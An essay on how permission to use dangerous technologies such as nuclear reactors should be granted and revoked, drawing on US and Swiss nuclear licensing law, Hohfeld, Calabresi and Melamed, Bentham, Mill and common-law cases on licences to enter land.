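# Revocable licences or entitlements: how permission to use powerful technologies should be granted

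## What separates a revocable licence from an entitlement?

A licence permits an act that the law otherwise forbids. Governments use licences to control technologies that can do serious harm, such as nuclear reactors, medicines, aircraft and automated vehicles. Whoever designs a licensing scheme must decide how easily the state can withdraw permission. An authority may end a revocable licence before its term, on stated grounds or at its own discretion. The state may remove an entitlement only on strict grounds, by fair process or with compensation. The choice matters most when a regulator learns, some years after granting permission, that the activity is more dangerous than anyone had thought.

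Under the U.S. Code's *License required* provision, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody in the United States may possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence from the federal regulator, today the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could have made this licence very weak, so that a company could run its plant only until the Commission changed its mind, for any reason or none. It could also have made the licence very strong, so that the company could run the plant for as long as it lasted, and the state would have to pay if it wanted the reactor shut. Either licence would let the company run the reactor lawfully, and everyday talk of a "right to operate" covers both. They differ only when the state wants the reactor to stop.

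### Hohfeld's four positions

The American law professor Hohfeld (1913) complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. He distinguished them by the other party's legal position in each case.

A *liberty* (Hohfeld preferred "privilege") to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. Before it has a licence, the company has a duty not to run the reactor. The licence ends that duty, and in Hohfeld's scheme it doesn't need to do anything more. The company may also have a duty to run the reactor, for example because it has contracted to supply a city with power. Hohfeld made the same point about a landowner who has promised someone that he will enter his own land. The landowner has both a liberty and a duty to enter.

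A person has a *claim-right* when someone else owes them a duty. Having a liberty does not by itself give someone a claim-right. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to leave him alone. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he cannot get at the food does not wrong him. The reactor licence similarly gives the company no claim that rivals stay out of the business, and the U.S. Code's *Commercial licenses* (2018) provision requires the Commission to issue such licences on a "nonexclusive basis". The company does have claims against trespassers and saboteurs, but it would have them without a licence because it owns the site.

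A private licence, such as a software or copyright licence, is an owner's permission for a use that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. A public licence lifts a general prohibition, and the authority that issues it need not own anything. Essert marks this difference in *Property in Licences and the Law of Things* by separating government-issued licences from permission to use another person's property.

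A *power* is the legal ability to change someone's rights or duties by a voluntary act. The person whose rights or duties can be changed has what Hohfeld called a *liability*, which need not involve owing anything. One of his examples is a gift made in expectation of death. The recipient owns the thing at once, but the giver can take it back while still alive. A reactor operator is in much the same position if the Commission can revoke its licence.

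An *immunity* is protection against another's power. Hohfeld's main examples were tax exemptions. A company with an exemption does not have to argue that the tax is unwise, because the tax authority has no power to impose it on that company.

The weak and strong reactor permissions give the company the same liberty, but the weak one gives it no immunity against the state's power to withdraw that liberty. A licence is revocable because its holder lacks this immunity.

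Immunities come in degrees, though, and they hold against particular parties. A competitor has no power to end the company's licence. The Commission can revoke it, but only on the grounds Congress listed in the U.S. Code. The Act gives no protection against Congress. Under a modification clause in the U.S. Code, the terms of every reactor licence can be changed by amendments to the Act or by the Commission's own rules. Breach of any Commission regulation is a ground for revocation, so the Commission can create new grounds by making new rules, and the operator has less protection than the list suggests.

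Most liberties exist because no law forbids the act. People may whistle in the street, for example, and no office can withdraw that permission. Hart (1972), in *Bentham on Legal Powers*, drew on the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham to distinguish a bare absence of duty from a permission that is an exception to a general ban. Bentham's example of such an exception was the ordinary citizen's power of arrest. The reasons against laying hands on other people still apply to a suspect, but other reasons outweigh them. Bentham thought a landowner needs no exception to use the land, because there is no general reason against people using land and the rule forbids only non-owners to use it.

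A reactor licence fits the arrest pattern. The hazard that led Congress to ban unlicensed reactors remains after the Commission grants a licence, but the expected benefits and the safeguards outweigh it for the time being. If that is right, it is natural for the permission to end when that balance changes. A holder who wants immunity from revocation is asking for something more, which needs its own justification.

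### Five choices

How secure a permission is depends on who must prove safety or danger, how long the permission lasts, the grounds and procedure for ending it, and the compensation if it is ended. American reactor law has rules on each of these, and some make a licence more secure and others less.

The burden of proof matters because nobody knows the risks exactly, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is unclear. At the start the company carries it. Under the U.S. Code the Commission may grant a combined licence, which covers both building and running a plant, only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will conform to the licence, the Act and the rules. The licence sets out criteria for the finished plant, and the Commission must find that the plant meets them before it can operate. Outsiders who object at this stage, however, carry the burden themselves. The Commission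 publishes a notice at least 180 days before fuel is first loaded, and people whose interests are at stake then have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant fails one of the criteria and say what specific danger follows, so general doubt about reactors is not enough. Even if the Commission grants the hearing, it must let the plant run in the meantime if it is satisfied that the public has adequate protection.

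A commercial reactor licence runs for at most forty years from the authorization to start operating, and the Commission may renew it, according to the text of the Act at OpenJurist, an online law library. The length of a licence is a poor guide to its security unless one also knows what can happen during the term. For example, one operator might hold a five-year licence that the state cannot touch, and another a forty-year licence that the state can revoke for cause. If the regulator discovers a serious flaw in year two, the first operator can continue for three more years, while the second may have to stop. By year six, the second operator is more secure, because the first operator's licence has expired without the state having to prove anything, and that operator must show again that its operation is safe.

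The Commission may revoke a reactor licence if the company made false statements in its application, failed to build or operate the plant as the licence requires, or breached the Act or the rules. The U.S. Code also allows revocation without any failing by the company, if the Commission learns by any means of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application. An honest and careful operator can therefore lose its licence because knowledge has improved. Under a separate section of the Code, the Commission may suspend or revoke a licence if a court finds that the company broke antitrust law in the licensed activity.

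Under the Swiss *Nuclear Energy Act of 21 March 2003* (2003), by contrast, the authority "shall withdraw" a licence when the holder no longer meets the conditions for granting it or ignores an order even after a reminder. In Hohfeld's terms, both regulators have the power to revoke, but the Swiss regulator has a duty to use it on these grounds, where the American regulator has the liberty not to. A Swiss operator that fails the conditions therefore has less hope of leniency, even though the grounds for revocation are no wider than in the United States.

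Procedural rules can delay a revocation or allow the state to act immediately. The US Commission must grant a hearing to anyone whose interest a revocation may affect. But in cases of extreme importance to national security or public safety, it may enter and operate the plant before going through the usual steps. In Switzerland, withdrawing a plant's general licence is a more political decision. The Federal Council, the country's executive, makes it, and parliament must approve it. Withdrawing the general licence also ends the construction and operating licences.

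The American rules on compensating reactor owners are odd. Under the U.S. Code, the state must pay "just compensation" for the use of a plant if it takes the plant over in an emergency, or keeps it running after revocation because the public needs the output. But the revocation provisions include no payment for the loss of the licence itself, so an owner may get nothing under them if the state shuts the reactor down.

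The table below rates four designs by how much security each gives the holder. They are pure types, and real schemes mix them.

| Choice | Permission at will | Fixed-term licence, revocable for cause | Must-issue licence, open to anyone who qualifies | Constitutional right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | Weak: the state need prove nothing | Medium: the holder proves safety at entry and renewal, the state proves cause in between | Medium: the applicant proves only that it meets published criteria | Strong: the state must justify any limit |
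| Duration | Weak: until the authority changes its mind | Medium: until the term ends | Medium to strong: for as long as the holder qualifies | Strong: no end date |
| Grounds for ending it | Weak: any or none | Medium: a list | Medium: the holder no longer qualifies | Strong: only what the constitution allows |
| Procedure | Weak: notice at most | Medium: notice and a hearing | Medium: the same, and applicants can also challenge a refusal | Strong: courts can overrule the regulator and often the legislature |
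| Compensation | Weak: none | Weak: usually none | Weak: usually none | Varies: common for property, less so for other rights |

The must-issue licence is the hardest to classify, because it mostly protects people applying for a licence rather than those who already hold one. Hohfeld described something close to it in his account of innkeepers. A traveller who applies properly and offers payment has the power to impose on the innkeeper a duty to take him in. A qualified applicant has the same kind of power over a regulator that must issue. But this power covers only getting the licence, and a legislature could combine it with almost any rule about losing it.

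American reactor law borrows from this design. Once a plant under a construction permit is finished and the Commission finds that it conforms, the Commission "shall thereupon issue a license" unless someone shows good cause against it. Such a duty protects applicants more when the criteria are exact. Congress told the Commission to regulate medical and research reactors as lightly as its duties allow, but the same section of the U.S. Code bars any licence that "in the opinion of the Commission" would be inimical to national security or to public health and safety. Because the test is the Commission's own opinion, an applicant can do little to compel it to issue a licence.

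### Consent or a price

Where the state does pay to end a permission, somebody has to set the price. Under what Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call a *property rule*, anyone who wants to remove an entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a value that an outside body, such as a court, has set. The reactor company could therefore refuse every offer and keep running under a property rule, but under a liability rule it could only dispute the sum and would still have to stop.

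Calabresi and Melamed argue for liability rules mainly on the ground that bargaining can fail. They imagine a tract of land, Guidacres, that 1,000 people own in equal parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The land is therefore worth $10 million to the town and $8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner can guess that there is $2 million to share, and if enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the sale collapses. Under a liability rule, a public body avoids this by setting the price and compelling the sale. A state that had to buy back reactor permissions would face a similar problem, perhaps a worse one, since an operator who knows that the public is frightened can demand a high price.

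The argument against compulsory purchase is that the official price may be wrong. An owner who says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him may be bluffing, or he may love the place, and his neighbours' sales at $10,000 do not show which. Calabresi and Melamed accept that compulsory purchase will sometimes pay too little and sometimes too much, but they defend it on the ground that the market can do worse.

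Their third category is the *inalienable* entitlement, which the holder may not sell even to a willing buyer. They justify such rules partly by the harm a sale can do to third parties, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours suffer. Reactor licences are partly inalienable, apparently for the same reason. Under the U.S. Code's *Inalienability of licenses* provision, a company may not transfer its licence without the Commission's written consent. The Commission judged one operator fit to run the plant, and the people living nearby have an interest in who replaces it.

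A licence that the state can revoke for cause, without paying, fits poorly into this scheme. The holder cannot veto revocation, so no property rule protects the licence against the state, and the state pays nothing to remove it. The holder's protection is that the state must first establish a ground and follow a procedure. Price alone therefore cannot measure how secure a permission is. A licence with no compensation but very narrow grounds for revocation may be safer in practice than one the state can buy out cheaply whenever it likes.

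Before all of these, Calabresi and Melamed ask which side should have the entitlement to begin with. The reactor company wants to operate, and its neighbours want to be free of the risk. If each neighbour could veto that risk, the company would have to buy consent from every one of them before it started. Calabresi and Melamed argue that having to bargain with all possible accident victims in advance would rule out many worthwhile activities. A public licence replaces those bargains with one collective decision. If the company then holds its permission under a property rule, the public can end the danger only by paying whatever the company asks. If the state can revoke the permission without paying, the company bears the loss when the decision turns out to have been a mistake.

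## Did Bentham think that every right is held on probation?

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), who gave utilitarianism its systematic form, thought a society should abolish any right once abolishing it would do more good than keeping it. But he also thought the state should nearly always compensate the people who had relied on that right. Taken alone, the first view makes every right sound probationary, though that is not Bentham's term. He described the proper standing of a law as "defeasible perpetuity", meaning that a law should last indefinitely unless the facts or reasons behind it change.

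According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), the Genevan exile Étienne Dumont assembled Bentham's volumes on civil and penal law from early drafts and published them in French in 1802. Other people edited or translated many of Bentham's works with little control from him, so it is unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of one sentence. His main doctrines are safer to rely on because they recur in works written decades apart.

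### The case against permanent rights

In August 1789 the French National Assembly adopted its Declaration of the Rights of Man and the Citizen. Under its second article, every political association exists to preserve the "natural and imprescriptible rights of man", namely liberty, property, security and resistance to oppression. Bentham wrote a furious reply in 1795 and 1796. Readers long knew it as *Anarchical Fallacies*, a title that came from his French editor (Alexander, 2003, *Bentham, Rights and Humanity*).

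In *Critique of the Doctrine of Inalienable, Natural Rights*, an abridgement of the essay, Bentham found three claims in the article: that people had rights before they had governments, that no government can abolish those rights, and that governments began with a contract. He denied all three. The claim about abolition matters most for licences. In Hohfeld's terms, the Assembly was asserting that citizens had an immunity against every legislature, including itself and all future ones.

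Bentham argued that rights come from law and law comes from government, so people who live without a government have no rights. In other writings, he treated a legal right as a fact about what officials are ready to do. If a man has a legal right to a coat, officials are ready to protect him in wearing it. Someone who says that the man has a *natural* right to the coat is only expressing an opinion that he ought to have a legal right to it, and no official need be ready to do anything.

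Bentham agreed that people without legal protection badly need it, and he thought their misery was a good reason to create rights. But he distinguished a reason for wanting a right from the right itself, writing that "hunger is not bread". Anyone who argues from need must therefore show that creating the right would do good, and cannot assume that it already exists.

A right that needs that kind of justification can also lose it. Bentham wrote that a society should keep a right for as long as the right is advantageous on the whole, and should abolish any right once abolition becomes advantageous. He added that judging this requires knowing exactly which right is in question, at what time and in what circumstances. He complained that the French had jumbled everything together under words such as "property" and "liberty". On this view, the question "Is property inviolable?" has no answer, but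 "Should this company go on running this reactor, given what inspectors found last month?" has one, although it may be hard to find.

Bentham's claim that only law makes rights does not settle how long rights should last. A legislature could create a right by law and promise never to repeal it, and on his account that right would be real because officials would stand ready to enforce it. To settle how long rights should last, he needed a separate argument against permanent laws, which he gave in *The Book of Fallacies*.

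Critics have mostly attacked the essay on other grounds. Bedau, in *What Are the Anarchical Fallacies Jeremy Bentham Discovered* (1998), objected that Bentham defined fallacies as deceptive arguments, whereas the Declaration is a manifesto of aspirations. Alexander answers that talk of what governments "can" and "cannot" do works as an argument, because people use it to justify resisting the law. Bentham's doctrine about abolishing rights doesn't depend on which of them is correct.

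Another of Bedau's charges bears more directly on licences. Bedau saw a contradiction between Bentham's view that existing laws are in force whatever their merits and his view that laws should pass the test of utility. Alexander replies that the first view describes the law and the second evaluates it. Bentham wanted many laws repealed but did not think them void. It follows that a licence that has become harmful remains in force until someone with authority ends it, and the holder breaks no law by using it in the meantime.

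Bentham did not oppose strong protections either. According to Schofield, in *Jeremy Bentham's ‘Nonsense upon Stilts’* (2003), he did not object to calling something a right if the speaker meant a moral claim founded on utility. He thought "securities against misrule" was a clearer name for what people needed. A utilitarian can therefore argue for a right that is very hard to remove, but must explain what good comes from making it so hard to remove.

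### Why the dead should not govern

*The Book of Fallacies* (1824) is Bentham's catalogue of bad arguments against reform. He had sorted his examples into nearly fifty types by 1811, according to The New Dawn's *Bentham's Fallacies, Then and Now*. One type is the fallacy of irrevocable laws, which a politician commits by asking an assembly to reject a useful measure solely because an earlier legislature forbade any such measure, either for ever or for a period that has not yet ended.

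Bentham's main objection to irrevocable laws was that a government can find out what its country needs now but can only guess what it will need in ten years. Such laws therefore leave decisions to people who could not have known the relevant facts, instead of to those who can. He pictured the nineteenth century shutting its eyes so that the eighteenth could lead it blindfold. Even if the earlier legislators were wiser, they could not have known facts that had not happened yet. They would also have had to care about their successors as much as the successors care about themselves, which he thought nobody would claim. He also argued that if each century could bind the next, eventually nobody would be free to legislate.

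Bentham thought an immutable bad law could be worse than the rule of Nero, because a living tyrant may revoke a law in a prudent or kindly moment, while a dead one can't be persuaded to.

This fills the gap in the earlier essay, and it fits dangerous technologies well, since a regulator usually knows least about them when it grants the first permissions. But it assumes that later legislators will use their better information well. People who want permanent rights often fear that a later government will be corrupt or will panic. Bentham knew of this worry, but his first answer to it was a poor one. He mocked the French for supposing that no future government would be honest enough to decide which rights to keep, while claiming perfect wisdom for themselves. He gave a better answer in the constitutional writings of his later years, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts,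 he worked on ways to limit and control political authority.

He also proposed a more modest safeguard, that legislators publish their reasons with each law so that their successors can check whether the facts still hold. The law continues until the facts materially change or the reasons no longer seem satisfactory, and the legislature then alters or repeals it. This is what Bentham meant by defeasible perpetuity, and it differs from probation in its default. An employee on probation loses the job if nobody confirms it, whereas Bentham's laws stay in place unless a reformer can point to something that has changed. A reactor licence on this model would record the safety findings that justified it, and a regulator who wanted to revoke it would have to say which finding no longer held.

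Defenders of permanent laws often called them contracts. Bentham replied that a contract is only a means to an end, and that a state should keep its contracts as long as keeping them produces more happiness than changing them. He conceded that this usually meant keeping them, because a government that breaks its word causes alarm. He made an exception for changes that came with adequate compensation for whoever lost by them.

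He then applied the rule to privileges that a sovereign grants to a particular class of subjects, which he took to include government contracts with individuals. The sovereign should never have granted such a privilege if it was likely to reduce general happiness. But he claimed that revoking it without adequate compensation would not increase happiness, because the holders' happiness counts for as much as anyone else's. He thought a government that meant to depart from a commercial treaty should give notice, allow traders enough time to withdraw their capital, and compensate their losses as far as possible.

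So Bentham's attack on irrevocable laws already contains a rule for revoking things fairly. He saw that a state might pay a token sum and call it adequate, but he replied that a dishonest government could just as easily deny that the contract existed or explain away its meaning. That reply seems hasty, because a court may find it much easier to enforce a flat prohibition than to value a loss.

One of Bentham's examples concerned hereditary courts and offices in Scotland. The Act of Union between England and Scotland reserved these to their owners as "rights of property", but Parliament abolished the hereditary courts in 1747. The English jurist William Blackstone saw no threat to the union in this plain breach of its terms, yet he warned that changing the liturgy of the Church of England without the church's consent would greatly endanger it. Bentham took this as a sign that people appeal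 to permanence selectively.

### What the law owes to people who relied on it

In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham argued that property is nothing more than a settled expectation of benefiting from a thing. Owning a thing cannot consist in holding it, because a man in London may own a piece of cloth in the Indies while the coat on his back belongs to someone else. Without laws, a hunter can expect to keep his catch only while nobody finds his cave, he stays awake to defend it, and he is stronger than his rivals. Bentham wrote that law turns this thread of expectation into a cable, and a farmer will then enclose a field and wait for the harvest.

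Bentham's defence of reform and his defence of property both start from the idea that law creates property. The law can therefore also abolish it, but doing so hurts people who have arranged their lives around it. Reliance on a legal position, when the law itself has encouraged that reliance, is a *legitimate expectation* in the broad sense, and Bentham thought the legislator owed it "the greatest respect".

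Bentham divided the harm from attacks on property into four evils: non-possession, pain of loss, fear of loss and the destruction of industry. Suppose a government seizes a mill. The miller no longer has its income, which is the evil of non-possession. He also suffers the pain of loss, because he had built his plans around the mill and perhaps inherited it from his father. The other two evils spread to other mill owners, who hear the news and start to fear for their own mills. If seizures continue, they stop building because they do not expect to keep what they build. Bentham blamed this destruction of industry for the decay of once-rich provinces under Ottoman rule, and he credited security with the prosperity of the North American colonies.

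Bentham took the principle to an ugly conclusion. He wrote that the legislator's first duty is to maintain the existing distribution of property, both in America, where the cultivator owned the land, and in Russia, where the cultivator was a slave. He admitted that these arrangements did not produce the same amount of happiness, but he argued that nobody can redistribute property without stripping someone of it and alarming everyone else, and that the new distribution would need correcting the day after. The slave's own insecurity hardly figures in this reasoning. Any principle that protects established expectations will favour the people whom the law has favoured so far, who may have had no good claim to begin with.

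Still, Bentham was a reformer who cared a great deal about how reforms were carried out. He thought reason justified dissolving the monasteries, but that greedy rulers had done it cruelly. He would have banned the monasteries from taking new members. The monks would have lived out their lives there, the houses would have emptied, and the state could have used the savings as they came in. This approach works well for an institution that is merely useless, but a dangerous plant would remain dangerous until the last permission ran out.

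He was just as firm that a state abolishing public offices with no useful function must fully compensate the holders. It may gain only by turning a permanent expense into a temporary one. If such an office costs £500 a year, for example, the state should keep paying the present holder for life and save the money after that. Part of his reasoning was that when the state simply stops the salary, one person loses a livelihood, while the benefit is spread over millions of taxpayers in shares too small to notice. Abolishing a thousand posts this way would make a thousand people poor without noticeably enriching anyone.

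People usually answered that private interests must give way to the public interest. Bentham replied that the public is only a collection of individuals, each of whom counts. If the state may ruin one of them to enrich the rest, he argued, it has the same reason to ruin a second and then a thousandth. His own utilitarian reasoning does not support this conclusion, because the reason for imposing a loss depends on how much others gain, and that gain may shrink or disappear with the next case. The argument is surprising from a utilitarian, and closer to the objections critics later raised against him.

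Bentham became a claimant himself. He had designed the panopticon, a circular prison whose inmates would be under constant watch, and the Penitentiary Act of 1794 authorised a new prison in London. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the government at first supported his plan, and he spent considerable sums of his own money on it. He admitted defeat in 1802, and in 1812 the government closed the matter and paid him £23,000 in compensation. His anger lasted for many years, which suggests that money does not fully make up for a disappointed expectation.

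Preventing an expectation from forming does less harm than disappointing it later. Bentham advised legislators to act before people had formed expectations, and compared a lawgiver who could do this to a sculptor with a fresh block of marble. Where people already had expectations, he recommended that a new law take effect at a distant date, so that those with existing interests would have time to prepare and the young would grow up expecting the new rule.

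Bentham noticed that some things suit this method better than others. A man who digs up a diamond thinks of it as his at once, partly because he could hide it whatever the law said, so a law that gives it to somebody else will disappoint him. But nobody can pocket a mine, an island or a shipwreck. If the law has already said that finders may not keep these, the finder never starts to think of them as property. A nuclear reactor is clearly more like the mine than the diamond. Bentham still saw a reason to let discoverers keep something, because the reward encourages people to look.

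In *Pannomial Fragments*, his notes towards a complete code of law, Bentham turned this into a "disappointment-preventing principle". When several people compete for a benefit, the law should normally give it to whoever would be most disappointed to go without it. Suppose a family has lived in a house for twenty years and a stranger discovers an old document that might give him a claim to it. The family should normally keep the house, because the stranger has made no plans that depend on having it. Bentham made an exception for cases where a different decision would produce more happiness, after allowing for probabilities, but anyone who claims that a case is exceptional has to prove it.

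Applied to licences, this would put the burden of proof on the state. A regulator that wanted to end an established permission would need evidence that the public would gain more than the holder would lose. Bentham let probabilities count, so the regulator would not have to wait for an accident. He also confined the principle to property, power, rank and similar benefits, but placed the safety of the person under the wider principle of providing security. People who live next to a dangerous plant would therefore have their own claim to security, whether or not they had come to expect it.

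### Whether the two halves fit

Together, these texts suggest that the state may always end a right but must usually compensate the holder. Suppose that closing a chemical works would cost its owner £5 million and spare the neighbours harm worth £8 million. Bentham would close it, because the gain exceeds the loss. If the state then paid the owner £5 million, the payment would move money from taxpayers to the owner, and the works would still be worth closing. But the owner would be less disappointed, and the owners of other works would have less reason for alarm.

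Bentham said nearly this about privileges. We can only infer that he would have treated revocable licences differently. If the state owes compensation for disappointing an expectation, a holder who knew from the start that the licence might end has less to be disappointed about and so a weaker claim. Bentham's footnote on a deduction from owners' property gives this inference some support. He wrote that if the owners knew the amount beforehand, a lesser pain would replace the pain of disappointment. His remarks on mines and shipwrecks also support the inference.

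The owners in the footnote, however, knew exactly what they would have to give up. A company has no such certainty if the regulator may close it some day for reasons not yet decided. It avoids the shock of a broken promise but still fears loss, which Bentham also listed as an evil. A licence that the state can revoke only on narrow, published grounds is closer to the fixed deduction than one it can revoke at will. So the inference works best for licences that are only moderately revocable.

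A regulator's actions also affect what people expect. Bentham warned that a law shapes expectations only if people believe that officials will enforce it. His example was a French rule, from the time of the financier John Law, that limited how much money people could keep at home. Everyone assumed they could get away with breaking it. Similarly, if a regulator has not revoked a licence for thirty years, holders will probably expect to keep theirs, even if the terms allow revocation. Revoking one would then cause much of the disappointment that those terms were supposed to prevent.

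The argument also risks circularity. If a warning removes the need for compensation, a government could mark every title deed "revocable" and never pay anyone. Bentham could not accept that, since nobody would sow a field under such a deed. Making a right revocable therefore needs a justification specific to that right and its circumstances. For a dangerous technology, the justification is that people are likely to learn more about the danger later, whereas new knowledge about a wheat field would rarely give the state a reason to take it back.

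Bentham's case for full indemnity is also weaker for dangerous activities than for sinecures. He claimed that revoking a privilege without compensation would not increase happiness. That is plausible if the state stops paying a salary, because one person's loss is then the taxpayers' gain. It is false for the chemical works, where closure without payment still leaves people £3 million better off overall. The benefit to the neighbours is also large enough to notice, since some of them might otherwise have died. Compensation could still be worthwhile, because it would reduce disappointment and alarm, but a clear warning in the licence could also reduce them somewhat, at less cost. Modern courts have their own rules about when the state must pay, and few of them follow Bentham closely.

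### Poisons and public houses

A state can also control a dangerous thing without requiring a licence. Bentham wrote at length about "preappointed evidence", which people create at the time of a transaction in case somebody disputes it later. Signatures and witnesses on a contract are examples. John Stuart Mill edited these writings and published them in 1827 as *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he applied the idea to the sale of poisons.

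Mill wrote that the state would be right to ban poison if people used it only for murder, but that poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, which a ban would prevent. He thought such restrictions mainly infringe the buyer's liberty, since selling affects other people and so comes within society's control. In his view, a compulsory warning label infringes nobody's liberty, because no buyer can wish not to know that the thing is poisonous. But he objected to requiring a doctor's certificate from every buyer, because this would always make poison more expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible to get.

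Mill proposed that sellers of poison keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, and the exact kind and quantity sold. The seller would also ask what the buyer wanted the poison for and write down the answer. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might require a third person to be present. These rules would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes, and the records would help to trace a poisoner.

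A register leaves the buyer's liberty intact and gives the seller a duty, so there is no permission for the state to revoke. It suits things that are easy to hide, like Bentham's diamond, because the authorities know who has the poison without having to search for it. But it deters criminals by making them easier to catch, so it will not deter one who does not mind being caught, and it does little about accidents. That makes it a weak safeguard against hazards that could kill thousands of people at once.

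In the same chapter, Mill accepted revocable licences for selling alcohol to be drunk on the premises. He would let only people of known or vouched-for respectability sell it. He would withdraw the licence if the keeper's connivance or incapacity led to repeated breaches of the peace, or if criminals used the house to plan offences. He thought any further restriction was unjustifiable in principle, including limits on the number of beer-houses meant only to make drink harder to get.

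Mill's two schemes differ in who creates the danger. The poisoner is one buyer among many, so a record of each sale is enough to find the culprit. A disorderly public house is a continuing source of trouble, and a nuclear plant is more like the public house. Mill would end the licence of a keeper who can't control the house, even one who means no harm. But he did not discuss a keeper who runs an orderly house and loses the licence because doctors have discovered that beer is more harmful than was thought. Bentham's argument from changed facts is more useful for that case.

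### Do such rights protect anyone?

Many philosophers think that a right which gives way whenever overriding it would increase total happiness is useless when its holder most needs it. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), described rights as trumps that individuals hold against collective goals. If people have a right to speak, the state may not silence them merely because the community would be somewhat happier. Hart, in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), discussed a deeper complaint, that utilitarians value persons only as the places where happiness occurs. He doubted that Dworkin had found a secure basis for rights either.

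Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, set out the complaint, without endorsing it, using the example of killing. A classical utilitarian says killing is wrong because of its consequences, such as the grief and fear it causes among other people. If those effects do not occur, or someone neutralises them, this reason against killing disappears. If the side effects are good, they become a reason to kill. The utilitarian can add that the victim's future pleasure is lost, but then creating a new person with an equally pleasant life would make up for it, and hardly anyone believes that.

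Bentham's account of property is open to a similar attack. Two of his four evils, the spreading fear and the decline of industry, are side effects in Frey's sense. A government could largely avoid these effects by robbing one unpopular person quietly. The victim would still suffer the pain of loss, but a large enough benefit to others could outweigh it.

The utilitarian reply is that people need security more than almost anything else, and that case-by-case exceptions destroy it. Mill argued in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a right is something society ought to defend a person in having, and that rights protect security, the most vital interest of all. Bentham thought that judges who depart from the written law to do good can do only limited good, while there is no limit to the harm or alarm that may follow once people can no longer predict decisions. On this view, officials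 should respect rights even when breaking them seems to do more good, because officials who allow themselves exceptions will make too many and other people will find out.

This is a good reason to make rights firm in practice, but it does not explain why a secret betrayal wrongs the person betrayed. Bentham's willingness to leave Russian slaves as they were also shows that the argument can fail badly when the law has given someone nothing to expect. The objection still has much of its force where life or bodily freedom is at stake.

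Dworkin's view that rights trump the general interest has much less force for licences. Dworkin himself denied that people have a general right to liberty. If New York makes Lexington Avenue one-way, he argued, the general interest is enough to justify the change, and a driver who wants to go the other way has no right that trumps it. A company's wish to keep running a reactor seems closer to the driver's wish than to a dissenter's claim to speak. The company may have a good claim to fair treatment, and perhaps to money, but not to keep running the reactor whatever the danger.

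The neighbours have a stronger claim than the company, since they may lose their lives. Bentham would weigh the danger to them against the benefits to everybody who uses the electricity. On a theory like Dworkin's, the state may be forbidden to expose them to more than a certain level of danger for the sake of cheaper power. Such a theory could require the state to revoke a licence that Bentham would leave in place.

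## When does a licence become property?

Bentham thought property was a settled expectation that the law protects. On that view, a licence that nobody ever revokes could gradually become property. Common-law judges started from a narrower idea, which they worked out mainly for people with permission to be on someone else's land.

### Permission to enter land

Chief Justice Vaughan gave the classic definition of a licence in *Thomas v Sorrell* (1673), reprinted in legalguide.ie's *Licences General*. A licence "properly passeth no interest" in anything, and only makes lawful an act that would otherwise be unlawful. The case concerned a public licence that let the Vintners' Company sell wine despite statutes restricting the trade. The Crown had granted it, and Vaughan used private permissions to explain its effect. If a landowner lets a man hunt in his park, the man is not trespassing, but he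 gains no property. If the landowner also lets him take away the deer he kills, he has a grant of the deer as well as a licence to hunt.

This rule could be harsh. In *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), Wood had bought a four-day ticket to the grandstand enclosure at Doncaster races for a guinea. The steward had him thrown out during the races for alleged misconduct on an earlier occasion, and kept the guinea. Wood sued for assault. The judges assumed that he had behaved himself this time, but still ruled against him. They thought that a right to stay on another person's land for a fixed period was an interest in land, much like a right of way, and that only a deed (a document under seal) could create one. Wood had no deed, so he had only a licence, which the steward could end at any time even though Wood had paid for it. He might have had a claim for breach of contract, but he had not brought one.

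The judges did accept that an owner cannot use revocation to take back something he has already transferred. They approved an earlier decision about a man who bought hay lying in a farmer's field, on terms that let him come and fetch it. The farmer locked the gate and the buyer broke it open, which he was entitled to do because he owned the hay and the permission to enter went with it. Lawyers call such permission a licence coupled with an interest. The rule would not have helped someone who only had permission to walk across the field, because it depended on the buyer's ownership of the hay.

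In *Hurst v Picture Theatres* (1915), the English Court of Appeal greatly extended this exception. Hurst had bought a cinema ticket, but the staff wrongly believed that he had not paid, and a porter lifted him out of his seat. The cinema relied on *Wood*. Lord Justice Buckley replied that on this view a theatre could sell one seat three times in an evening, ejecting each buyer to make room for the next. He held that the ticket granted a right to see the show, and that the permission to enter was coupled with that right. He also held that the cinema had agreed, for money, not to revoke the permission until the show ended. Hurst did not need a deed, because courts of equity could enforce such an agreement without one and Parliament had merged those courts with the common-law courts.

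In *Cowell v. The Rosehill Racecourse Company Limited* (1937), the High Court of Australia refused to follow *Hurst*, with one judge dissenting. Chief Justice Latham thought Buckley had confused a contract with property. He wrote that fifty thousand people who pay to watch a football match do not obtain fifty thousand interests in the ground. He compared the ejected racegoer to a worker whose employer wrongly dismisses him. The worker can claim damages but cannot insist on going back into the building, even though his living matters at least as much as an afternoon at the races. In Hohfeld's terms, the racecourse on Latham's view has a duty not to revoke the licence but keeps the power to do so.

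The House of Lords sided with ticket-holders in *Winter Garden Theatre (London) Ltd v Millennium Productions Ltd* (1947), though it relied on contract more than on property. Viscount Simon said that a well-behaved spectator who has paid to see an event may stay until it is over, because that is what the parties agreed. The case concerned a company that had hired a theatre, first for six months and later at a weekly price, under an agreement with no term on how the owner could end it. The Lords held that the licence was not perpetual and that the owner could end it on reasonable notice. The company failed to show that it had been given too little time to pack up.

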